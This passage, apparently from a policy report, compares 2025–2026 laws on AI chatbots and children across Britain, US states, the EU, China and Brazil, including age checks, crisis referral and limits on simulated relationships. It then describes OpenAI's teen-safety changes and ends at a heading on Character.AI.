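Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 carries heavier fines than either Australian law, up to 10% of global revenue, but it doesn't cover many chatbots. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that the Act covers a chatbot that people use as a search engine, that produces pornography, or that operates on a service where users encounter one another's content. It generally doesn't cover an app that only talks to one child at a time and doesn't search the internet. In a Commons exchange in Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*, an MP complained that the law left out one-to-one conversations, the source of some of the worst harm.

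Coverage therefore depends on how a company built its product. A companion app on which users publish characters for one another is probably covered, but an app that offers the same conversations only with characters the company made may not be. The gap attracted attention when Ofcom acknowledged that it lacked the power to act against a nudification tool in Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

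Two Acts that received Royal Assent at the end of April 2026 allow ministers to close the gap. The Crime and Policing Act lets them extend the Online Safety Act, by regulation, to illegal AI-generated content and to the use of AI in serious offences. It does not cover replies that are dangerous but lawful, which Stephenson Harwood considers a serious risk for children. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets ministers order a service to keep out children below a certain age, block some features for them, or impose curfews and time limits. Privacy Laws & Business' *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act adopted* (2026) reported that this second Act brings chatbots within the Online Safety Act. Stephenson Harwood, in a more detailed account, says it only creates powers, and companies have no new duties until ministers use them.

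Some members of both Houses wanted duties straight away. MPs rejected a proposal to make developers of harmful chatbots criminally liable (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). Two days after the MPs' debate, a member of the House of Lords protested that chatbots were already grooming and coercing children, and called the government's offer of a report by the end of the year "process, not action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

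The British government set out part of its plan in mid-2026. Chatbots would have to use effective age checks to keep children away from features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction", the law firm CMS reports. Teenagers could still use mainstream chatbots. Critics replied that the rule would not cover general companion apps, where children can become dependent on characters they created. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, indicated that wider measures would follow.

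In May ministers were aiming to lay regulations by the end of 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government commits to introducing social media restrictions for children* (2026). The law gives them 12 months from a progress report due in July, plus six more in exceptional circumstances, which could extend the deadline to early 2028.

Britain went further than Australia on fake nudes. The Crime and Policing Act makes it a crime to make or supply a nudification tool, and Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) says the offences apply to companies as well as individuals. A developer can therefore be prosecuted in Britain for an app that Australia would order a store to take down.

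### California

American law on chatbots and children comes mostly from the states. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures in 2026, of which 16 became law. Jones and Wirz list 15 states with chatbot laws, not all of them about children, in *AI chatbot regulatory developments*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that California's and New York's laws were the most comprehensive (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

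California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must disclose that the user is talking to an AI and have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

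Because the extra duties to children depend on what the operator "knows", an operator that never asks a user's age, or that believes a false birth date, may owe a child no more than it owes an adult. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, removes the advantage of not knowing. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its new duties start on 1 July.

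Both laws define a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong expect this definition to cover some general assistants. The laws exempt customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.

How an operator determines age depends on how the user reaches the chatbot. Under a separate Californian law, a phone or computer's operating system collects the user's age when somebody sets up an account and passes an age bracket to apps (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over). A chatbot app must request this signal, and the law then treats the operator as knowing the user's bracket. A website opened in a browser may get no signal, so the operator must make a reasonable determination that the user isn't a minor. Draft regulations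 from the state's attorney general would accept facial age estimation, government identity documents, and cryptographic techniques that confirm whether someone is a minor without disclosing anything else. They would not accept a user's own declaration of age.

An operator that admits children has many further duties from July 2027. Before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, it must assess the risks to children, including severe psychological harm. It must publish a child safety policy, submit to independent audits, and switch off push notifications and memory between conversations by default. When it concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or else offer the child direct contact with a crisis line. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*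 also lists limits on advertising and the use of data, and default settings that only a parent can change.

Much of this regulation is meant to hold the company accountable, and it covers the company's internal work as well as the chatbot. An operator that identifies minors and turns them away avoids nearly all of it, and need only check ages and publish a description of how it does so. For a small company, keeping children out may well cost less than an audit.

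### New York and Colorado

New York's law, S9051B, is much more specific about how a chatbot may talk. It forbids companies to offer twelve categories of "unsafe" features to minors, or to any user whose age they have not checked. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and its text sets a start date of 1 January 2027, though a news report mentioned in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) gave 1 June.

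Two of the twelve are plainly content rules. A chatbot may not produce sexually explicit material or promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse. Most of the others are relationship rules. The chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is a real or fictional human, is alive or feels emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
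- present output as its own opinion, or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- bring up the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
- use health information or other personal matters that it learned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults

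The remaining two categories cover designs that put engagement ahead of safety, and any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general identifies in regulations.

Some of these categories are hard to apply even in an ordinary conversation. If a girl asks which of two essay openings is better, a useful answer sounds like an opinion, and "good start" might be flattery. A chatbot that agrees to be her French tutor may be implying a professional relationship. Gluck called the categories "broadly worded and somewhat undefined" and said it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. Regulations may settle some of these questions, but companies have to design for 1 January without knowing what the answers will be.

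The law covers companion apps and any other generative AI system with a conversational interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Bots for customer service, research, efficiency or technical help are exempt only if they can't respond on other subjects. ChatGPT can respond on almost any subject, so it appears to be covered, though Bot Mutiny found no ruling on this.

A company can offer the barred features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. It can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information it collected as soon as the age check ends, unless another law requires otherwise.

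Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each affected child as one violation, the maximum penalty for 10,000 children would be $250 million. The attorney general can also ask a court to make a company destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a company that serves one trained model to the whole world, losing that model could be worse than the fine. An early version of the bill would have let injured users sue. The legislature removed that right, whereas the Australian Parliament added one at the last moment.

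Colorado's 2026 law has the widest age requirement of the American laws discussed here. According to Eichen and Leong, it requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. They infer from the attorney general's draft regulations, published in August, that largely the same techniques would meet both Colorado's and California's requirements. A company could then build one age check for both states, if the final rules agree.

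### Congress

Federal law could replace some of this or add to it. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill, would require chatbot users to have accounts and verify their ages, and would ban AI companions for minors. A rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, would require family accounts for children and a parent's consent for teenagers. Neither was law when New York acted in October, and LaCasse described the states as legislating in the absence of federal action. The GUARD Act seems to have got furthest. According to an undated post by Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, it is heading for debate on the Senate floor, and its drafters distinguished companion platforms from educational and general-purpose chatbots. That distinction would matter a great deal, because the Australian figures suggested that most of children's emotional conversations with AI take place in general assistants.

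Federal attempts to override state AI laws have mostly avoided child safety laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order also called for a federal law that would displace state AI laws but leave child safety protections in place. That exemption does not expressly cover the lawsuits, so it gives the states only partial protection. Companies can also bring their own challenges.

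### One 15-year-old in four cities

Suppose a 15-year-old girl uses a companion app whose character has a human name, remembers what she told it last week and asks how she is feeling. She signed up with a false birth date that puts her age at 19.

In December 2026, a girl can still pass as an adult in most places by giving a false date of birth. In Los Angeles, SB 243's extra protections apply only if the operator knows she is a minor, and it probably doesn't. In New York, S9051B hasn't taken effect. In London, the Online Safety Act may not cover the app at all. The false date should make little difference in Sydney, where an app that can produce sexual chat without safeguards has to check her age by a better method, although the law there still allows the character to call itself her best friend.

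The table shows what a child using a chatbot would encounter in early 2028 if every law takes effect on time and Britain carries out the plan it announced in mid-2026.

| | Sydney | London | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit chat | Harmful to children under the general duty | No access to features designed for it | Limited since 2026; broader child-safety duties from July 2027 | Banned |
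| Acting as her friend | Restricted if it also fosters dependence | Nothing specific in the plan | Manipulation restricted, friendship not banned outright | Banned |
| Memory of earlier chats | General duty only | Nothing specific in the plan | Off by default | No use of health or personal matters |
| Proving that a user is an adult | No particular method | "Effective" checks for sexual features | Device signal in apps; stronger methods on websites | Choice of methods, one without an identity document or anonymous |
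| Threat of suicide | General duty only | Nothing specific in the plan | Tell a linked parent or offer a crisis line | May not promote suicide or discourage seeking help |

One design could come close to satisfying all four cities. The company would treat every user as a child until they proved otherwise. The child version would refuse sexual and self-harm material, would not pose as a human or a friend, would not carry personal matters over between sessions, and would offer a crisis line whenever the girl seemed to be in danger. Only adults who wanted the full product would have to prove their age, so she would never have to prove that she was 15. California would still require audits and Australia would still require risk assessments, but these don't change what she sees.

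Switching off a chatbot's memory for children satisfies both California's default and New York's ban. But California's law seems to let parents turn it back on, which parents in New York cannot do. New York's ban may also have an unintended effect. If a child writes on Monday that she wants to hurt herself and returns on Tuesday, the chatbot is not allowed to use what it learned on Monday. If the same happened in Sydney, a court might well ask why the company ignored a danger it knew about. New York's law may leave room for a separate safety system to keep a record, but the wording of the ban contains no obvious exception for safety.

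Checks on adults raise different problems. A company could rely on the age signal from a phone in California, but the signal is only as accurate as the age somebody entered during setup. If the girl set up her own phone as a 19-year-old, California would treat the operator as knowing that she was an adult. New York might regard the same signal as an adult's self-declaration, which it doesn't accept. OpenAI's arrangement in Italy would also need changes to comply in New York. It offers a selfie or an identity document, which seems to meet New York's requirement for a choice, but its contractor keeps the images for up to seven days, and New York requires immediate deletion. ChatGPT's age prediction is also in doubt, because the techniques Eichen and Leong list from California's draft regulations don't include guessing age from a person's behaviour.

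The laws conflict less over notifying parents than they first appear to. California lets the operator choose between a linked parent and a crisis line, so a company can use the crisis line everywhere without contacting families. A company that prefers to alert parents has to know who they are, which is difficult if a teenager's account is anonymous. Britain might involve parents in a different way. Privacy Laws & Business notes that ministers can now raise the age of digital consent from 13 to as high as 16. If they set it above 15, a company that relied on the girl's consent to process her data would need a parent's agreement before she started using the chatbot, whatever she later talked about.

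Some parts of the strict common design would harm a product much more than others. A general assistant loses little by refusing explicit chat with teenagers or showing them a crisis line, so these measures are the most likely to spread worldwide. Removing opinions, praise and memory would make the assistant noticeably worse, including for every adult who hadn't passed an age check. Companies can also easily confine these restrictions to New York, because its law treats conduct as outside the state if the user is physically outside New York. They therefore seem more likely to build a separate New York version, or check New Yorkers' ages, than to offer a chatbot without opinions worldwide.

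A companion app that adopted the common design would no longer offer a companion, because its character could not be human, even in fiction, or have any relationship with the girl. The company can leave New York, or stay and turn away everyone under 18, which would also lighten its duties under California's law. Turning minors away keeps the revenue from adults and requires only an age check that works.

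## What the European Union, China and Brazil require, and whether the laws are converging

California and New York wrote laws specifically for chatbots. The European Union has so far relied on broader laws about online platforms, AI and personal data, none of which covers all the chatbots children use. China regulates simulated relationships directly. Brazil's general child-safety law for digital services is broad enough to include AI.

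### The European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online services. Its Article 28 requires online platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, and in July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on how to do so. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, explain that the guidelines encourage age checks in high-risk settings such as pornography and gambling. Under the guidelines, a company should consider how accurate a method is, how reliably it works in practice, how easily children can get around it, how far it intrudes on users' rights and whether it excludes some people. If several methods work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive. However, Article 28 doesn't require platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is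 a minor. Lueks and colleagues therefore regard age checks as recommended, and perhaps politically expected, but not legally required.

Many chatbots fall outside Article 28 because it applies to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store material for their users and make it available to the public. A chatbot usually answers one person in private. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) described such products as in a "regulatory grey zone". As in Britain, an app is more likely to be covered if its users publish characters for one another. Article 28 also exempts small companies, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to €10 million, which probably exempts some companion apps.

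On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT creates by January 2027, including harm to minors and to users' mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Age assurance is one of the remedies the DSA suggests for services of this size.

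The Commission's designation of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA) rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people don't experience ChatGPT as a search engine. When the Commission designated Snapchat, it covered the social network but not private messaging. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine, but the question is open. It matters a good deal for children, because a teenager can talk to ChatGPT about her loneliness for an hour without triggering a web search. A rival with fewer than 45 million search users in the EU has none of the extra duties that come with designation.

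The EU's AI Act covers chatbots of every size. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A companion chatbot that begs a 15-year-old not to log off may well be exploiting her age, but a regulator would also have to show that it changed what she did and that it had caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. This test is demanding, and it is difficult to apply to dependence that develops gradually.

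The Act also requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The chatbot disclosure duty still took effect on 2 August, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment also banned AI practices that generate sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

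Individual countries add their own rules. Italy's AI law of September 2025, Law 132, requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI. From 14, teenagers can consent for themselves if the company explains clearly how it will use their data. In Italy, OpenAI requires a parent or guardian to help users up to 17 restore a deactivated account. This goes further than Law 132, so the law can't be the whole reason for it.

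On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed a much stricter law, the EU KIDS Act, which would bar children under 13 from social media and limit 13- and 14-year-olds to an hour a day, with fines of up to 6%. Reports differ on its chatbot rules. Stanciuc's *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (2026) reported that the Act would switch off AI chatbots for minors, while ABC News' *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13* (2026) described a ban on chatbots for under-13s. Both could be right if chatbots were off by default for older children and unavailable to younger ones. On 11 November the Commission also proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law with nearly twenty new obligations that relies heavily on the KIDS Act, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Neither proposal is law yet, and the European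 Parliament and national governments may change both.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and style of speech. Customer service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants and study aids are exempt unless they also offer such interaction. A homework tutor that regularly comforted its pupils could therefore be covered.

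Article 14 contains the strictest provision, which bars providers from offering minors a virtual partner, virtual relative or similar intimate relationship, even with a parent's permission. For other human-like services, a child under 14 needs a guardian's consent. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors and then switch them to a minors' mode with time limits and reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of how the child uses the service, block particular characters and restrict spending.

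Several duties protect adults as well. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), Article 8 prohibits flattering users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and Article 10 prohibits providers from making the replacement of human contact a goal of their service. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details it must collect at registration. Article 18 requires providers to remind every user after each two hours of continuous use, and to give dependent users a separate warning. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links the two-hour reminder to signs of dependence, but the article's wording does not.

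The fines are far smaller than those in the previous section. The highest is 200,000 yuan, or about US$30,000, and it applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. Losing access to the market is a greater threat to providers. The authorities can order a provider to stop offering its service, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

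These measures have little direct effect on American companies. They don't mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins think it unlikely that they extend to services run from abroad. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China anyway. A Chinese company with customers abroad could apply the rules in other countries too, but MiniMax, one of the best-known makers of companion apps, already runs one app for China, Xingye, and another, Talkie, for the rest of the world, so it has already done much of the work of splitting its product. The measures also require training data to conform to "socialist core values", which affects the trained model itself and which few companies would want to apply elsewhere.

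Chinese scholars have also criticised the measures. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precision Regulation of Human-Like AI Interaction Services*, argue that they define vulnerable groups too simply and don't make clear exactly which companies they regulate. The two propose adding a user's mental state to the criteria for vulnerability and setting separate duties for companies that deal with users directly and for those companies' suppliers.

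### Brazil

Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, Law 15.211, dates from September 2025 and took effect in March 2026. It applies to any digital product or service that is aimed at minors or that they are likely to use, wherever the company is based. It therefore covers general assistants and companion apps regardless of whether they count as platforms, search engines or something else, which makes its scope much simpler than that of the EU's rules.

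Brazil's statute requires companies that offer material unsuitable for under-18s to use a reliable age check, and it expressly rules out self-declaration. Operating systems and app stores must supply an age signal. Companies must also choose default settings that discourage compulsive use, and the statute's minimum protections include regular expert reviews of AI tools for child safety. The maximum fine is 10% of the company's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais for each violation.

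The statute was written mainly for social media, games and pornography. It requires a social media account held by a child under 16 to be linked to a parent's, but has no comparable rule specifically for companion chatbots. It doesn't clearly forbid a character that claims to love a child, though a regulator could argue that such a character encourages compulsive use. That dispute would be much like one under Australia's duty of care.

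### The 15-year-old in Berlin, Shanghai and São Paulo

Take the same girl as before, with the same companion app and the same false birth date.

In Berlin, the app has to make clear that her companion is an AI. If the app offers hardcore pornography, German youth-protection law requires an approved identity check, so the false birth date should not get her in. The companion may keep acting as her friend unless this amounts to seriously harmful manipulation. Germany sets the age of digital consent at 16, so a parent may have to agree too. Lueks and colleagues point out that an age-checking service may itself need parental consent to process a child's data, but doesn't know that the user is a child until it has checked.

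The app in Shanghai must take effective steps to find out that she is a minor and then move her to the minors' mode. Its AI companion can't act as her boyfriend or older brother. It is less clear whether it can act as a friend, because the ban covers partners, relatives and other intimate relationships but doesn't mention friendship. At 15, she doesn't need a parent's consent for the services still open to her. If she threatened to kill herself, the provider would have to contact her guardian or emergency contact.

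Brazil's law would treat the girl much as Australia's does. An app that offers sexual chat couldn't rely on the false birth date she entered, but the statute has no specific rule against a character that calls itself her best friend.

### How similar the laws have become

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) is one of the few close comparisons of these rules. It covers the Australian industry code that applies to chatbots, OpenAI's own safety policies and two American laws from 2025, California's SB 243 and New York's SB 3008. The New York law is the earlier of the two and applies to AI companions for users of all ages.

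The researchers read the texts and sorted each measure by its purpose. Their relational and accountability measures correspond closely to relationship rules and accountability rules, while "locks and blocks" combine content rules with age checks. They did not measure what chatbots produce or how many people are harmed, so the comparison can show which law has more parts but not which protects children better. They acknowledge that they studied only a few places, all in the Global North.

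Each approach lacked something that another had. Australia's code was strong on locks, blocks and accountability, with complaint systems and yearly reports to eSafety, but had little on relationships. The two American laws required disclosure and crisis referral but no age checks. OpenAI had the most developed relational measures, such as moving a distressed user to a less emotive model, but nobody outside the company could enforce them. Fraser and colleagues thought the Australian mixture of industry drafting and public enforcement was the most promising template. (Ciriello has an honorary advisory role at eSafety, which the paper discloses.)

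They also found weaknesses common to all three. Telling people that they are talking to an AI is easy but has limited effect, because users often know this and become attached anyway. Treating children as the vulnerable group leaves out adults who are isolated or ill. A list of specific risks does not address the power a company gains when people depend on it emotionally. They recommended adding an open-ended duty of care, but warned that Britain had started with a similar ambition and ended up with fairly specific rules.

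Lawmakers have since filled several of these gaps. New York and California have passed laws requiring age checks, and Australia has passed a general duty of care and a clause on simulated intimacy. The comparison was out of date within months of its presentation in June. Each place added roughly what it had lacked and another had, which is some of the best evidence that the laws are converging.

The table compares the rules in seven places, including those that have passed but don't yet apply.

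| | Disclosure that it is an AI | Response to suicide risk | Limits on sexual material for children | Age checks | Limits on simulated relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | No specific rule | Mostly national laws | Recommended for platforms | Seriously harmful manipulation only |
| China | Yes | Contact guardian or emergency contact | Banned for all ages | Yes | No virtual partners or relatives for minors |
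| Brazil | No specific rule | No specific rule | Yes | For unsuitable material | General limits on compulsive use |
| Australia | No specific rule | General duty from late 2027 | Yes | If the product can make restricted material | Intimacy that fosters dependence, from late 2027 |
| Britain | No specific rule | No specific rule | On services the law covers | On services the law covers | None |
| California | Yes | Crisis line, with a parental alert as an option from July 2027 | Yes | From 2027 | Manipulation, from July 2027 |
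| New York | Yes | Crisis line | From 2027 | From 2027 | Friendship and human feelings barred for minors, from 2027 |

Limits on sexual material are the most common requirement, though Britain and the EU have large gaps in theirs. Age checks are nearly as common, but lawmakers agree on little about them except that users' own statements of their age are unreliable. They differ on which products need a check, which methods count and what age limit applies. Italy and China let children use some AI services without a parent's consent from 14, Germany's age of digital consent is 16, and many American protections last until 18.

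Crisis referral rules differ more than they seem to. New York's 2025 law has the chatbot direct the user to a crisis service, which a company can do without knowing who the user is. China's requires the company to telephone or message somebody in the user's life. German law generally requires digital services to let people use them anonymously or under a pseudonym where this is technically feasible and reasonable. A company could hardly use one sign-up process that collected an emergency contact from everybody, as China requires, and also followed the German rule. The Chinese and German rules are not nested, in Frankenreiter's sense, so a company can't satisfy both just by obeying the stricter one.

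Relationship rules vary the most. Olunrewaju wrote in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* that Australia, Britain, California and New York generally regulate particular categories of content. That fairly describes most of the early duties, but not New York's new law. In *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence*, Xin (2026) compared China's draft with the first New York and California laws. Xin argued that the two states treated AI as a neutral tool, left the relationship to the user and intervened only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China tried to protect people's real social ties. The contrast has since narrowed, and New York's rules on what a chatbot may pretend to be to a 15-year-old are now closer to China's than to Britain's.

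### Who copied whom

Two laws can resemble each other because one legislature copied the other or because both reacted to the same problem. Only copying would count as a de jure Brussels effect. Copying is easiest to recognise in details that a legislature working alone would probably not have chosen.

New York's 2025 law and California's SB 243 both set a three-hour interval for reminders. Nothing in psychology makes three hours the right interval, so the match supports Fraser and colleagues' claim that the Californian law "closely follows" New York's. Still, SB 243 was already before the Californian legislature in early 2025, months before New York enacted its law that May, so the idea of regulating companions probably didn't come from New York even if some of the wording did. California also narrowed New York's exemption. New York exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" tasks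 such as research, which may include ChatGPT, while California exempts only bots used solely for such purposes.

China settled on two hours. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* connects the country's draft measures to the case of a Chinese teenager who became addicted to a chatbot and harmed herself, and mentions similar cases abroad. The American laws followed the suicides of teenagers, and parents of the victims contributed to the drafting. Legislators in Beijing and Sacramento could easily have arrived at requirements for disclosure, reminders and crisis help by asking what might have prevented these deaths. News of a death also spreads much faster than the text of a law, so the same few cases may have influenced lawmakers who never read one another's bills.

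The rules on fake nudes look even more like separate reactions. Within eight months in 2026, Britain made supplying the tools a crime, the EU added its ban to the AI Act, and Australia gave eSafety the power to have the apps removed from stores. All three acted after the scandal over Grok's nudification tool at the start of the year. If one had copied another, they would probably have chosen more similar legal instruments.

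The EU has the best claim to be the source of the disclosure rule, since its AI Act dates from 2024 and the American companion laws from 2025, although California had required some commercial and political bots to identify themselves since 2019 and China had labelling rules for AI-generated content from January 2023. On children's access to online services, the EU seems to be borrowing from other countries. Scott (2026), in *Von der Leyen Moves to Lock Down Social Media for Under-15s*, expected the Commission to "follow other jurisdictions" in restricting social media, chatbots and games, after pressure from European governments that were preparing their own bans. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had said a year earlier that she was watching Australia's social media age limit closely.

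Australia is therefore the most likely source of the age limits. Its minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect in December 2025, and Lueks and colleagues list France, Portugal, Austria and Denmark among the countries that planned bans for 2026. Fraser and colleagues think the Australian limit also made age checks for chatbots easier to accept. The European proposal may turn out stricter than the Australian ban, because it would extend the idea to chatbots, which Australia has not closed to children.

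Australia's code could also affect developers elsewhere without another legislature copying it. Fraser and colleagues note that it covers sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and obliges them to enforce terms requiring their customers to comply with Australian law. A developer in Toronto might then have to follow an Australian rule because an American website's terms require it. There is no evidence yet of how many developers would change their products as a result.

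California's influence outside the United States is harder to see. Chinese academics have read the American laws, and Dong and Wang draw on foreign experience for their proposed reforms, but they hope the result will become a Chinese model for other countries. This is closer to Crum's account, in which governments watch one another's experiments, than to Bradford's, in which one large market sets the terms. That could change if the KIDS Act passes with its chatbot rules intact, because the EU would then have a strict rule for others to copy, and companies can't easily leave its market.

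## What the large AI companies changed, and where

Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from the companies' own announcements and help pages and, for OpenAI, from the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. These documents can reasonably be read as case reports. They describe what a company said it changed, where and when, but they have no comparison group, and the company chose what to include. A model may also fail to follow a rule in the Model Spec.

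The table lists the main changes. None of them is an exit.

| Change | Date | Users affected | Where | Company's reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: parental controls | September 2025 | Teenagers with linked parents | Worldwide | Teen safety | Uniform |
| OpenAI: age prediction | 20 January 2026 | Accounts that seem to belong to under-18s | Worldwide, but months later in the EU | Teen safety, and more freedom for adults | Uniform, with a delay |
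| OpenAI: ChatGPT for Teens | 18 August 2026 | Under-18s | Worldwide, with full access in Australia three weeks later | Learning and safety | Uniform |
| OpenAI: compulsory age check | In force by late 2026 | All ages | Italy | Legal requirements | Local |
| Character.AI: end of open-ended chat | 25 November 2025 | Under-18s | Worldwide | Feedback from regulators, experts and parents | Uniform |
| Character.AI: age checks | From late 2025 | All ages | US first, Australia in early 2026 | To enforce the ban | Uniform plan, introduced by country |
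| Meta: pause on AI characters | Announced 23 January 2026 | Teenagers | Worldwide | New version in preparation | Uniform |
| xAI: no editing of real people into revealing clothes | 14 January 2026 | All ages | Worldwide, through Grok's account on X | To stop non-consensual sexual images | Uniform |
| xAI: no new images of real people in underwear or swimwear | 14 January 2026 | All ages | Where such images are illegal | Local law | Local |

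### OpenAI's teen version and the ways into it

On 16 September 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* that ChatGPT should respond to a 15-year-old differently from an adult, and that it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom where these conflicted. The company also warned that it might ask for identity documents in some countries, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users*. So OpenAI expected from the start that ChatGPT would treat teenagers the same everywhere but that age checks would differ by country.

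Parental controls followed within two weeks. A parent whose account is linked to their teenager's can set quiet hours, receive alerts, turn off ChatGPT's memory and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. Families have to opt in, so the controls do nothing for a teenager whose parents don't know about the account.

Age prediction doesn't depend on parents. When the software classifies an account as probably belonging to someone under 18, ChatGPT cuts back on graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, material promoting extreme beauty standards, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age. People who use ChatGPT without logging in also get a more protective version, according to OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026).

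In January OpenAI promised to bring age prediction to the EU "in the coming weeks". It was still promising the feature "soon" in the blueprint, published in May, so Europeans waited more than three months. The feature has probably arrived since, because OpenAI tells Italian users, on a help page updated in November, that verifying their age exempts them from age prediction. OpenAI attributed the delay to unspecified regional requirements. Il Sole 24 Ore, the Italian business newspaper, notes that such systems fall under both the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. The GDPR seems more likely to have delayed this safeguard for children, since software that infers age from people's habits has to analyse a good deal of personal data.

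During those months the behaviour rules were the same everywhere, but which children they protected depended on location. A 15-year-old who gave her real age got the safeguards in both Toronto and Paris. If she had signed up as a 19-year-old, age prediction might have detected this in Toronto and switched on the protections, but OpenAI wasn't running age prediction in Paris.

The August version added relationship rules. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model shouldn't "call itself a friend" or suggest that it has feelings or is sentient, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026). Break reminders now come more often and stress that users don't have to answer ChatGPT straight away. OpenAI added parental alerts about violent threats in July, and now also notifies linked parents of conversations that suggest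 an eating disorder. Employees review each flagged conversation before OpenAI notifies a parent, which it aims to do within an hour. Doing that worldwide means judging conversations in many languages at any time of day, so it is probably one of the more expensive parts of the teen version.

Australian teenagers got the same rules, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens with safety in Australia* (Mitchell, 2026), but had to wait three weeks longer for full access. OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained the delay, which is short enough that it may have an ordinary technical cause. The company's help page on the teen version, updated in early December, lists no exceptions by country.

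The Italian check is separate from all this. OpenAI says the law requires users in "some locations" to verify their age, but it describes the procedure in detail only for Italy. It doesn't name the law, though the Garante's demands since 2023 are a likely source. Italians who lost their accounts by missing the deadline can recover them through a second contractor, the payments company Stripe. Passing the Stripe check restores access but doesn't change the age that decides which version of ChatGPT they see. An adult whom age prediction had misclassified as a teenager could therefore recover her account and still be in the teen version until she passed another check with Persona. Italy's rules appear to have added a condition for access to ChatGPT without changing the product itself.

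### Character.AI's worldwide ban

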